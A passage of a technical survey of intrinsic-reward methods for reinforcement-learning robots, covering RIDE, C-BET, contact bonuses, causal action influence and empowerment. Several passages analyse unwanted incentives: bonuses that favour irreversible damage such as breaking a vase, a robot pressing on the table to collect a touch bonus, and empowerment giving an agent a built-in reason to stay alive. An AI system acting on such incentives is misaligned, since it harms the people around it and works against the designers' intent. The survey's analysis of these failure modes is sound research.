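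Full observations can also make the count grow too slowly when the agent has changed something permanently. In the version of NovelD that counts pictures of the map, opening a door makes every position look new again, because the picture includes the open door. Henaff and colleagues found that this version succeeded in lava-filled rooms whose doors were open from the start, but failed when the agent had to open them, because the bonus encouraged it to revisit old places after opening each door. RIDE's count has the same property wherever the changed object is visible. After the robot breaks the vase, every view that includes the pieces starts from a count of 1.

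### Impact rewards for indoor robots

A robot with a camera also rarely sees exactly the same image twice, since even a tiny movement changes the pixels. *Focus on Impact* (Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues, 2021) adapted RIDE to this setting. Its simulated robot explores scans of real buildings and draws a map as it goes. The robot learns where to go next from the impact bonus alone, which is based on the distance between embeddings of successive camera images.

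They replaced the count in two ways. One version divides the floor into square cells and counts visits to each cell, whichever way the robot is facing. The other uses a pseudo-count like that of Bellemare and colleagues, computed from a density model, a network that estimates how probable a small greyscale image is. The pseudo-count has a minimum of 1, so it can only reduce the bonus.

Bigazzi and colleagues trained all agents in one set of buildings and tested them in others. They included two agents that received only the count part of the bonus, with the distance replaced by 1. The coverage reward pays for seeing more floor area, and the anticipation reward pays for an accurate map, which requires knowing the true layout during training. In the largest test buildings, after 1,000 steps, the averages over five runs were:

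| Reward | Area seen (m²) | Overlap of the map with the true layout |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 185.4 | 0.361 |
| Coverage | 193.2 | 0.409 |
| Anticipation | 174.8 | 0.484 |
| Count only, grid | 194.8 | 0.377 |
| Count only, density model | 172.4 | 0.418 |
| Impact, grid | 190.0 | 0.502 |
| Impact, density model | 212.0 | 0.481 |

The overlap is the area on which the two maps agree, divided by the area that either of them covers, so a perfect map would score 1. With the density model, adding the distance to the count improved both measures. With the grid, adding the distance meant that the robot saw slightly less floor but drew a much better map, and its average error in tracking its own position was 0.22 metres, compared with 1.25 metres for the count alone. In smaller buildings, all seven agents had seen between 60 and 63 square metres after 500 steps, so the choice of reward made little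 difference to how much area they saw.

The trained agents could also navigate to a given point. With perfect position readings, all of the agents succeeded in about 97% of attempts. With noisy readings, the agent trained with the grid version of impact succeeded in 92%, against 89% for anticipation and 86% for curiosity. Bigazzi and colleagues also put their agent on a real wheeled robot, which explored without getting stuck or hitting obstacles.

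In all these experiments, the robot could only drive and turn, so "impact" here means a change in the camera view. The results support RIDE's formula as a reward for exploring buildings, but they don't test whether it leads a robot to change its surroundings. Bigazzi and colleagues suggest that the density model could also work in settings where the agent does alter the environment. The grid could not handle those settings because it records only the robot's position.

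### RIDE in recent comparisons

RIDE's ranking depends partly on who implements the methods. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) rebuilt eight exploration bonuses in one software library and compared the results with those of earlier implementations. In Super Mario Bros., their version of RIDE succeeded in 50% of episodes, up from 23%, while curiosity stayed at 30%. In DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, RIDE fell from 25% to 12%, while curiosity and RND both rose from 0% to 60%. This almost reverses the original pattern, in which RIDE led in MiniGrid and gained nothing in Mario. The DoorKey results show that RIDE's lead over curiosity and RND is not general, even within MiniGrid. They don't refute Raileanu and Rocktäschel's results in the hardest mazes, because the DoorKey runs lasted only 10 million steps, much less than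 the longest runs in that earlier work.

Several comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use methods other than RIDE. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) cites RIDE's success in MiniGrid but uses curiosity, Never Give Up, E3B and a fourth bonus in its own experiments. *ARM-FM* (2025) tests three bonuses on DoorKey (curiosity, RND and disagreement between several forward models) and finds that curiosity performs best of the three. *CIG* (2026) includes RND and E3B among its baselines. The review of earlier work in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RIDE as encouraging changes that are both new and caused by the agent's decisions.

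Jiang and colleagues ran one of the broader MiniGrid comparisons, testing their own method against seven earlier bonuses, but not RIDE. Their method rewards the agent for reaching states that would take many steps to reach from anywhere it has been in the episode. It beat all seven bonuses, and in the hardest version of ObstructedMaze it needed about half as much experience as NovelD, the strongest of the seven. When the researchers added random noise to the observations in DoorKey, NovelD failed completely, while their method still performed well. They group RIDE with NovelD as methods that depend on an episodic count, which stops being useful when every state is unique.

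Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, rewards interaction without measuring distances. The program detects four kinds of event in MiniGrid: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. An automatic search chose how much to reward each event, and the reward it selected gave a bonus for the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each episode. On a KeyCorridor task that the search had not used, agents with this reward learned better than agents with a bonus for new views or with no bonus. But only 4 of 20 runs with it solved the task reliably, compared with all 20 runs with a hand-designed reward for exploring, picking up keys and opening the locked door. A general bonus such as RIDE can be used without knowing beforehand which changes matter, though that knowledge helped a great deal in this test.

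## Paying for rare changes and for contact with objects

RIDE's bonus depends on how far apart its learned embedding happens to place two states. C-BET, from Parisi and colleagues, uses two sets of counts instead of an embedding, and rewards a change for its rarity rather than its size. The agent first trains on this bonus alone, then uses the resulting behaviour as a starting point when it has a task in a new environment.

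### Counting changes as well as states

To record a change, the program joins the views facing north, east, south and west into one panorama. It subtracts the panorama before the action from the panorama after it, and the difference is the change c. Turning on the spot leaves the panorama the same, so it counts as no change. The bonus is

b = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c)),

where N(s′) is the number of times the agent has had this view in front of it, and N(c) is the number of times this exact change has occurred. Suppose an agent in a room with a key and a locked door has built up the following counts, which include the present step:

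| Action | N(s′) | N(c) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a step across familiar floor | 40 | 200 | 0.004 |
| Stepping into a new corner | 1 | 200 | 0.005 |
| Trying the locked door without the key | 60 | 500 | 0.002 |
| Picking up the key | 4 | 4 | 0.125 |

The reward for picking up the key is 30 times the reward for an ordinary step. Trying the locked door gets the smallest reward because all actions without an effect share one count. Reaching the new corner also gets a small reward because the agent gets there by an ordinary step. A plain count bonus of 1/√N(s′) would favour the corner, giving 1 for the corner and 0.5 for the key.

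Parisi and colleagues compared rewarding rare changes with rewarding large ones in a small gridworld. The observation is a grid of numbers, with 10 for the agent and 5 for the key. If an empty cell is 0, a step changes one 10 to a 0 and a neighbouring 0 to a 10, which is a distance of √200, or about 14.1. Picking up the key changes a 5 to a 0, a distance of 5. A bonus based on the size of the change is therefore larger for walking than for picking up the key, merely because the agent has a larger code number. C-BET gave its highest reward for picking up the key.

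This comparison used raw observations, so it doesn't show that RIDE, with its learned embedding, would also favour walking. Rewarding rare changes works only if the program can recognise a change when it happens again. If a door looked slightly different each time it opened, every opening would count as new. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that counts suit discrete environments better than continuous ones.

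Rewarding rare changes can also favour damage that the agent cannot undo. The robot in the corridor can open and close the door many times in an episode, but it can break the vase only once. The count for breaking the vase therefore grows more slowly, so the bonus for breaking it lasts longer.

### Why the counts reset at random

As the counts grow, every bonus shrinks towards zero. An agent without a task then has nothing left to learn from, so the counts have to restart from time to time. RIDE restarts its count at the start of each episode, but Parisi and colleagues show with a four-state chain why this can fail when the bonus is the only reward.

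The agent starts in A and can go to B or D. From B it can only alternate between B and C, and from D it can't go anywhere else. Each episode lasts ten moves, and the Nth visit to a state earns a bonus of 1/N. Going to B leads to five visits each to B and C, which earn 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 4.6. Going to D earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. If the counts reset after every episode, these totals never change, and the best policy never visits D. If the counts carry over, ten episodes spent in B and C bring each of their counts to 50. Another episode there then earns only about 0.19, while going to D would still earn 2.9.

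C-BET therefore resets its counts with a small probability p at each step, regardless of where episodes begin and end. Parisi and colleagues recommend a p no larger than 1 − γ, so that the counts last at least as long as the agent looks ahead. With γ = 0.99, they chose p = 0.001, which makes the counts last about 1,000 steps on average, compared with 640 for the longest episode. In one test, agents trained in a maze of seven rooms and then attempted ten other tasks. Agents trained with resets succeeded in 11.4% of episodes, compared with 1.7% for those trained without resets, whose policy was almost random.

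### Using the exploration policy in a new task

The exploration policy gives each action a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. In a new environment, the agent keeps these scores, f_i, fixed and learns a second set, f_e, from the task reward. Its policy is

π = softmax(f_e + f_i).

Suppose f_i is 2 for opening a door and 0 for the robot's other three actions. While the task scores are still near zero, the robot chooses "open" 71% of the time. If it later learns a task score of 3 for moving forward, it moves forward 68% of the time and chooses "open" 25% of the time.

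The agent receives no bonus while it learns the task, so it maximises only the task reward. The earlier training affects only how it searches, although the fixed scores keep biasing it towards interaction unless the designer fades them out.

### Transfer from three environments to ten

In their main experiment, Parisi and colleagues trained each exploration policy in three MiniGrid environments, with one set of counts for all three. The environments were KeyCorridor, one with a ball blocking a locked door, and a small maze of rooms. They then tested the policies in ten environments, most of them new. Some of the new ones hid keys inside boxes, which the agents had never seen.

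Before any training on the tasks, they ran each policy for 100 episodes per environment and measured its unique interactions and success rate. A unique interaction occurs when the agent picks up, drops, opens or closes something and causes a new change. Picking up and dropping the same key in the same place counts as two, however often the agent repeats it. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent happens to complete the task. C-BET did best on both measures and had some success in all ten environments. The success rate is the stronger evidence, because unique interactions are close to what C-BET rewards.

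Agents trained with a count bonus did well mainly in their training environments and similar ones, while those trained with RIDE, curiosity or random network distillation did little better than random behaviour. Parisi and colleagues explain that the networks learned MiniGrid's simple rules quickly, so the bonuses faded before the agents had learned to explore. This explanation fits curiosity and random network distillation better than RIDE, whose bonus is not a prediction error. RIDE's bonus still fell quickly in their experiments, though it had lasted in Raileanu and Rocktäschel's. One possible reason for the fall is that the forward model's loss favours embeddings that lie close together.

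C-BET's lead over the count bonus comes partly from the resets, which the count bonus lacked in the main experiment. In a further test, Parisi and colleagues gave both methods resets and averaged the success rates over three choices of training environments. C-BET succeeded in 33.6% of episodes, a bonus for rare states alone in 28.4%, and a bonus for rare changes alone in 18.2%. Other ways of combining the two counts succeeded in 30% to 32%. Rewarding rare changes therefore helped when added to state counts but worked poorly alone.

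The agent's behavior also depended on how the program defined a change. When the program compared only the views in front of the agent, turning always produced a change, and an agent rewarded only for rare changes spent 70% of its actions turning and 5% picking up, dropping, opening or closing things. When the program compared panoramas, the agent spent 21% of its actions turning and 20% handling things in those ways. A panorama is easy to obtain in a simulator, but a robot with one fixed camera would have to turn around after every action to capture one.

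C-BET is also vulnerable to noise that the agent triggers. In the seven-room maze, Parisi and colleagues added the ball from the tests of RIDE, which changes colour when the agent chooses "drop". The C-BET agent then chose "drop" 12.8% of the time, up from 6.0%, and its success rate on the ten tasks fell from 11.4% to 9.8%. The count agent also chose "drop" more often, but its success rate rose from 9.7% to 17.9%, apparently because it spent less time opening and closing doors and more time walking.

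C-BET agents that had first explored all three environments learned the tasks best overall, especially the hardest ones. Only C-BET solved the study's hardest version of ObstructedMaze, in which balls block the doors and boxes hide the keys. Agents using RIDE, curiosity or random network distillation did worse starting from the exploration policy than starting from scratch in all but the two easiest environments.

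No method learned to cross the maze of twelve large rooms, although RIDE had reached the farthest room in Raileanu and Rocktäschel's experiments. C-BET's exploration policy sometimes reached the goal before task training. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the random initial values of f_e disrupted this policy once task training began.

They also tested C-BET in Habitat, a simulator with realistic indoor scenes. The program reduced each view to a short code and counted how often each code appeared. After two million steps in one apartment, the C-BET agent had covered about twice as much of it as agents with the other bonuses. In seven new scenes, without further training, it visited more than twice as many distinct positions as any of the others. In many of these scenes, the other agents did worse than random movement. The agent could only move forward and turn, so these tests measured coverage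 and did not test interaction with objects.

### Rewarding changes outside the robot's body

C-BET counts any difference between panoramas, but some designers choose in advance which part of the observation has to change. In *Hierarchical RL Using an Ensemble of Proprioceptive Periodic Policies*, Marino, Gupta and colleagues (2019) divide the observation into measurements of the robot's own body and everything else. They train several simple movement policies that receive only the body measurements, and reward each one in proportion to how much it changes the rest of the observation. Another policy learns from the sparse task reward which movement policy to use at each moment.

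The movement policies also receive a repeating clock signal, which encourages a regular gait. With this method, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots learned to navigate mazes. In mazes with randomly placed goals, Marino and colleagues found that their robots usually reached the goal, while a standard agent never came close, even after training on the movement reward.

The designer has to specify which numbers describe the body. Raileanu and Rocktäschel object that this information may be unavailable or hard to obtain, for example when the robot's arm and the object it pushes appear in the same image. The tasks also involved walking, so a large change outside the body probably came from the agent travelling rather than moving objects.

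### Rewarding touch

A robot arm moving at random spends most of its time in empty air, where it learns little about objects. Several researchers therefore use touch as a sign that the robot is affecting something. *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (Vulin, Christen and colleagues, 2021) adds up the contact force since the start of the episode. Once the total passes a threshold, the robot receives a bonus of 0.25 at every remaining step, even if it touches nothing else. It receives 0.75 for each step the object is at its target, so it can still gain by completing the task. The threshold was 10 newtons for pushing and lifting an object, and 3 newtons for striking a puck.

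This bonus sped up learning on all three tasks, though it helped least with the puck task, which required a precise swing before a brief contact. The robot could also earn the bonus by pressing on the table. Vulin and colleagues found that careful placement of the force sensors was crucial to preventing this.

Rajeswar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Touch-based Curiosity for Sparse-Reward Tasks*, reward touch according to how unexpected it is, rather than by a fixed amount. A network predicts the force on the robot's fingers from the camera image, and its prediction error becomes the bonus. With this bonus alone, the robot tended to hold an object without moving it much, so they added a second bonus for errors in predicting the next image, with a weight to balance the two. Too much weight on the image bonus reduced contact, and too little led back to passive holding. With both bonuses,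 the robot opened a door in 98% of attempts, compared with 11% for curiosity based on images alone. It had already opened the door in 67% of attempts before receiving any task reward.

In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) found that a robot hand penalized for sudden force learned to avoid all contact. When the hand also received a bonus for being surprised by the penalty, it touched objects gently.

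### Counting which finger touches which surface

Force is a crude measure for a hand with several fingers, because it doesn't show which finger is touching which part of the object. *ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) divides the object's surface into regions and counts how often each finger has touched each one. A contact that has occurred n times before has a weight of 1/√(n + 1). The method averages these weights over all fingers and rewards the agent only when the average exceeds the highest so far in the episode.

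Suppose two fingers of a four-fingered hand touch two new regions. The average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the hand earns 0.5 times a scaling factor. If it keeps its grip, both weights fall to 0.71 and the average to 0.35, so it earns nothing more. If a third finger touches a new region at that point, the average rises to 0.60 and the hand earns the improvement of 0.10 over the earlier 0.5.

A contact that is useful in one situation may be useless in another, so the program groups situations by the object's current and desired positions and keeps separate counts for each group. Liu and colleagues tested this with a box that the hand had to push in one of two directions, depending on where the box started. The hand succeeded in every attempt with separate counts and in 18% of attempts with a single set. A second bonus rewards fingers for approaching regions they have rarely touched. Unlike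 C-BET, ContactExplorer never resets its counts. Its bonus can be allowed to fade because the robot also has a task reward to learn from.

Across seven simulated tasks, the hand succeeded in 86% of attempts on average with ContactExplorer, compared with 58% when it learned from the task reward alone. The touch-prediction bonus of Rajeswar and colleagues didn't improve the average, at 56%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt, irregular contacts of a many-fingered hand, which make force hard to predict. The difference was largest when the hand had to retrieve an object from a walled space, where it succeeded in 88% of attempts with ContactExplorer and 0% with every other bonus. Without a bonus, it reached only 33% even when it started in a carefully chosen position near the object. With either the contact bonus or the approach bonus alone, it reached 36%.

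In one test, a real robot had to pull an object out of a tightly packed row and move it to a target. The policy trained with ContactExplorer succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts, compared with 1 of 30 for the policy trained without it. Liu and colleagues note that the method suits repetitive tasks less well, because contacts that the robot must repeat soon bring almost no intrinsic reward.

Liu and colleagues' method requires the designer to supply much more than C-BET does. They specify points on each finger, the number of surface regions, and what counts as contact (a distance under 0.5 cm and a force above 0.01 newtons). During training, the program must also be given the object's shape, position and where it should end up. The bonus therefore contains part of the task description.

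*Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (Iten, Proshkin and colleagues, 2026) trains several models to predict what a robot will see and feel next, and rewards the robot for actions where their predictions differ. The designer chooses a weight for each sense. With weight on touch, a simulated gripper learned to grasp objects without any task reward, while versions with no weight on touch rarely engaged with the object. In a scene with four objects, the gripper concentrated on about one of them when only touch counted, and on about two when vision counted as well.

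The choice of measure also determines which side effects can earn a bonus. ContactExplorer counts contacts with one chosen object, so knocking over nearby objects earns no contact bonus but is not penalized either. The touch bonus of Iten and colleagues is not tied to a particular object, and they caution that it neither limits contact force nor prevents unintended contact with other objects.

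## Paying for the ability to influence: causal action influence and empowerment

A bonus for touch starts only at contact, but a robot arm hovering beside a box can already determine whether the box will move. Seitzer and colleagues reward this kind of control with causal action influence (CAI), a measure from information theory of how much the agent's choice of action affects the next state of one object, which the designer picks in advance.

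### Measuring influence in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If each outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. CAI applies this to an action and an object:

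C(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s),

where s is the current state, A is the action and S′ⱼ is the next state of the chosen object j.

Suppose that the robot in the corridor can only push or wait, with equal probability, and that the chosen object is the vase. Three situations give three different scores:

| Situation | Uncertainty about the vase's next state | Uncertainty left after learning the action | CAI |
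|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A push always moves the vase | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| A push moves the vase 80% of the time | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.61 bits |

In the last case, the vase moves 40% of the time overall, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. Learning that the robot waited removes all the uncertainty, but learning that it pushed leaves 0.72 bits, so an average of 0.36 bits remains.

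A push that always works scores 1 bit whether it slides the vase along the floor or breaks it. The score depends on how reliably the two actions lead to different results. Unlike RIDE's bonus, it doesn't depend on how large the difference is. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone would prefer one result to the other.

The robot also earns this bit before it acts, because the vase is within reach. If it breaks the vase and can't move the pieces, its influence over the vase falls to 0, so a robot that looked far enough ahead could earn more by standing next to the intact vase. But if the robot can push the pieces around in more ways than it could push the vase, it could earn more by breaking the vase.

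### Why the score belongs to a situation

People often decide whether an action caused something by asking what would normally have happened without it. Seitzer and colleagues avoid this comparison because the program would need a definition of "normally", and because some agents have no action that amounts to doing nothing.

Causal action influence uses the "but-for" test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. When an arm is near a box, every action counts as a cause of the box's next position, so the arm earns the bonus even if it moves away. The test can therefore separate situations in which the agent has influence from those in which it has none, but it can't separate the actions that affect the box from those that don't.

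For the same reason, the score doesn't need to reflect how the agent usually behaves. Seitzer and colleagues calculate it as if the agent chose among all its actions with equal probability. They prove that if the object's next state depends on the action under one policy, it also depends on the action under every policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. A robot that has learned never to push the vase still gets a positive score when it is next to the vase.

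### Estimating influence from experience

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to learn them. Seitzer and colleagues start from an equivalent formula:

C(s) = average over actions a of D( P(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ P(s′ⱼ | s) ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula compares the prediction for each action with the mixture of predictions for all actions. When a push works 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.48 bits for pushing and 0.74 bits for waiting, which again averages 0.61. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), Janzing and colleagues listed properties that a measure of causal influence should have and concluded that this divergence was suitable. Seitzer and colleagues show that CAI is a version of Janzing's measure for a single state.

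A neural network takes the state and an action and predicts where the object will be next, in the form of a Gaussian, or bell curve. It learns from the agent's past steps to choose the mean and variance that make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. To score a state, the program draws K = 64 random actions, predicts the outcome of each and combines the 64 predictions into an equally weighted mixture. The estimated influence is the average divergence of the predictions from this mixture. The divergence between a Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians has no simple exact formula, so the program approximates it and replaces negative results with zero.

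Suppose one action would move a box 5 centimetres and another would leave it in place. If the network predicts both results with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, the two bell curves barely overlap and the score is almost 1 bit. With a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, they overlap heavily and the score falls to about 0.16 bits. The score is therefore lower when the environment is more random or when the network has not yet learned to predict the object well.

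This gives CAI some protection against noise that the agent triggers. If the robot had a switch that set the corridor lamp to one of six colours at random, the lamp's score would be about 0.65 bits, compared with 1 bit for a switch that reliably turned it on or off. The agent can still earn a bonus from such noise, but in this case the bonus is smaller than the one for reliable control.

### How well the estimate detects influence

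Seitzer and colleagues tested the CAI estimate on a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and moves it to a target. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a state with influence scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. CAI reached 0.97, compared with 0.79 for a contact signal from the simulator and 0.84 for a score based only on uncertainty about the object's next position. An earlier method based on a neural network's attention weights reached 0.46, no better than guessing.

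The correct answers came from a rule that estimated whether the gripper could reach the object within one step. This puts contact sensing at a disadvantage, because it misses every state where the gripper could touch the object but doesn't. CAI also missed some of these states. In one episode with a brief touch, its score rose around the contact but stayed low for several steps while the gripper hovered nearby. Seitzer and colleagues expect a better prediction network to help, and note that their rule is also sometimes wrong.

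Detection was also harder in data from an arm moving at random, where only 3.3% of the steps involved any influence, compared with 45.3% in the main test.

The method assumes that the agent observes the full state. Otherwise, a hidden factor may affect both the action and the object, which statisticians call confounding. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive ones will appear to do worse. Similarly, suppose the robot in the corridor backs away whenever a visitor approaches, and visitors often move the vase. If the network's input leaves out the visitors, backing away will appear to move the vase.

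CAI also needs a state description that lists each object separately. In these experiments, the simulator supplied the object's coordinates. A robot with only a camera would first need another method to find the objects in its images. Seitzer and colleagues describe learning such a state description as an open problem.

### Rewarding robot arms for influence

With no task reward, the simulated arm learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes of 50 steps each. A touch would have been enough to influence the object, but holding it gives finer control. Suppose the arm has eight possible actions. When the gripper is beside the object, perhaps only one of them would move it, which gives a score of 0.54 bits. Once the gripper holds the object, each of the eight might carry it to a different place, which gives a score of 3 bits. In one run that Seitzer and colleagues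 examined closely, the scores were highest after the arm had learned to lift the object.

They then added the bonus to a sparse task reward, which was −1 at every step until the object reached its target and 0 once it was there. With a suitable weight on the bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without it. The comparison was demanding because both versions used hindsight experience replay, which lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the object's final position as the target.

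When the weight was too large, the bonus dominated the task reward. To limit this, Seitzer and colleagues capped the score at 2 and the total reward at 0. With a weight of 0.2, which they used in one comparison, the bonus adds at most 0.4, so the total reward for each step away from the target is at most -0.6. With a weight of 0.5, a step with strong influence could bring the total reward to 0, and the arm would gain nothing more by finishing the task.

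The bonus doesn't shrink as the agent gains experience, and gradually reducing its weight to zero didn't help. A bonus proportional to the score worked better than a fixed bonus given whenever the score passed a threshold.

The same estimate can also guide which actions the arm tries. In these experiments, 30% of the actions were exploratory. For each of these, the program sampled a set of actions and took the one whose predicted result differed most from the mixture, rather than choosing at random. In the example with eight actions, the arm moves the object, because the action that does so has a divergence of 3 bits and each of the others 0.19 bits. If nearly all the actions would move the object, the same rule selects one that leaves it alone. Choosing exploratory actions this way roughly halved the experience that the arm needed, and combining it with the bonus helped further.

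A third use of influence is to choose which past episodes to learn from. Seitzer and colleagues ranked the stored episodes by total influence and replayed the highest-ranked ones most often. The arm learned 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than with a standard method that favours steps where the agent's value estimates were most wrong. In one test, a rotating table moved the object without help from the arm. Such movement doesn't count as influence if it is the same whatever the arm does. With all three uses combined, the arm succeeded in up to 95% of attempts at the original task after only 3,000 episodes.

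### Empowerment

Empowerment, which covers everything the agent can sense, can also look more than one step ahead. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined it as

E = max I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n}),

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, S_{t+n} is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel. In this case, the agent is both sender and receiver: its actions are the message, and the environment carries the message to the agent's sensors.

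*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that if every sequence of actions has one certain result, the formula simplifies to the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach and tell apart.

A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applies this to an agent on a grid that can move in four directions or stay still. In five steps, the agent can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. If it can push a nearby box, two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. This raises its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 221 different results. A box that it can't push blocks some routes and lowers its empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can't sense the box, being able to push it adds nothing. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*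 (2021) also stresses that influence contributes to empowerment only if the agent can observe it.

The action probabilities that maximise the formula may differ from the agent's actual ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes them as a way to score a state, not a model of behaviour.

Salge and colleagues compare empowerment to owning a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to not owning one even if they have no bottle to open. An option counts whether or not it has any practical value. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an animal in total darkness that can produce a flash and see it gains empowerment from this ability even if the flash serves no purpose. At the other extreme, an agent whose actions make no perceptible difference has an empowerment of zero. Salge and colleagues treat this as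 equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a built-in reason to stay alive. (Some proposals for limiting side effects penalise empowerment instead of rewarding it.)

Empowerment is not primarily a reward for exploration. Salge and colleagues describe it as a way to identify good states once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, and an agent with high empowerment has no reason to investigate the rest of the world. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs an environment in which maximising empowerment is a poor way to gather information.

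### Why CAI is a lower bound on empowerment

For a single step, CAI and empowerment differ mainly in the action probabilities they use. CAI makes all actions equally likely, while empowerment uses whichever probabilities give the most information. In the earlier example of an arm with eight actions, only one of which moves the object, equal probabilities give 0.54 bits. If the arm took the useful action half the time, the two results would be equally likely and the information would rise to 1 bit, the maximum for two possible results.

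CAI is a lower bound on one-step empowerment, as Seitzer and colleagues point out. Empowerment is the maximum over all action probabilities, so it can't be smaller than the value for equal probabilities, which CAI uses. CAI also considers only one object, whose next state can't contain more information about the action than the full state does. The two measures can be close. When a push works 80% of the time, CAI is 0.610 bits and empowerment is 0.618 bits, reached by pushing about 44% of the time.

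The standard procedure for finding the maximum, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, can begin with the same calculation as CAI. It gives every action the same probability and computes each action's divergence from the mixture. It then multiplies each probability by 2 raised to the divergence in bits, rescales the results to add up to 1, and repeats. In the example, the divergences are 3 bits for the useful action and 0.19 bits for each of the others. The first round raises the useful action's probability from 1/8 to 1/2, which is already the best value.

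Most problems take more rounds, and the agent needs a new calculation for every state. The number of action sequences also grows quickly with how far the agent looks ahead. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million sequences of ten. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard procedure as too slow for a robot that must compute empowerment while operating, and proposes a faster approximation.

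CAI avoids these difficulties by fixing the action probabilities and looking only one step ahead. Like a one-step inverse model, however, it misses delayed effects, such as a door that opens three steps after the robot pulls a lever. Empowerment over three or more steps would include this effect. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that measuring how objects influence one another could eventually help CAI capture such chains of influence.

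### A four-legged robot that pushes boxes

*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses CAI to train a four-legged robot to push a box with its body. A high-level policy chooses the robot's direction and speed five times a second, and a low-level policy, already trained to walk, turns these commands into joint movements. The high-level policy receives a sparse reward when the box is at its target, a small penalty for abrupt changes in its commands, and a bonus for influence over the box.

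Learning to predict the box's movement from scratch would take a lot of experience, so Yuan and colleagues gave the program a simple rule. If the robot is close to the box and heading towards it, the box moves with the part of the robot's velocity that points towards the box. Otherwise, the box stays still. A neural network learns only the corrections to this rule, such as those for friction and collisions with walls.

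They also changed which actions the program samples. A walking robot can't reverse at full speed a fifth of a second after moving forward, so the program samples only velocities close to the current one. The score then reflects what the robot could do in the next step.

Above a threshold score, the weight of the bonus rises with the score, from 40 at the threshold to 120 at twice the threshold. Doubling the score from the threshold therefore makes the bonus six times as large, which favours strong influence over weak. Even then, the bonus is only about 0.03 per step, while a step with the box at its target gives a reward of 15 or 40, depending on the task.

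All three tasks had a fixed target. In the easiest, the robot pushed the box across open floor. In the next, a wall blocked the direct route, and in the hardest, the robot had to steer the box past several walls. Yuan and colleagues compared their method with a reward for staying close to the box and with two versions of random network distillation, one that rewarded novelty anywhere in the state and one that rewarded only novel states of the box.

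The version that rewarded novelty anywhere led to aimless exploration and failed at all three tasks. On the open floor, CAI, the reward for novelty of the box and the reward for closeness all worked well. In the two tasks with walls, only CAI and the reward for novelty of the box had notable success, and CAI ended with the higher success rate in both. CAI failed in those tasks when the program relied on the simple rule alone or on a network without the rule.

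Rewarding novelty of the box worked well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from specifying which object matters, though CAI still added some benefit. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a novelty bonus runs out in familiar places and draws the robot towards new ones, so the robot can abandon a promising route before learning to complete the task. Each method's average comes from three training runs, which is few for judging modest differences.

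In another test, the robot had to push a cart with two ordinary wheels and two swivelling ones. With CAI, it succeeded in about 90% of attempts, even though the rule still assumed an object that moves equally well in all directions. The best competing method did equally well. Yuan and colleagues also reused the learned correction. When they moved the target to random positions in front of the wall, a robot that started with the correction from the earlier task learned much faster.

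They then ran the trained policies on a real robot, a Unitree Go2, without further training. It pushed a 5.5-kilogram box to a target across open floor and around a wall. A motion-capture system tracked the robot, the box and the wall, so the robot still had the full information that CAI assumes during training. Yuan and colleagues describe these trials as successful but give no success rates.

### Comparing the future with and without an action

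Unlike CAI, *CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens with the agent's action to what would have happened without it, using a neural network that predicts future camera images. The paper works with world action models, which generate a robot's actions and predict what the robot will see next.

For each action under consideration, the model makes two predictions from the same starting point. One shows the future with the action, and the other shows how the scene would develop without it. A scoring function then rates both futures for the task, and the difference is the action's causal gain:

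G = score with the action − score without it.

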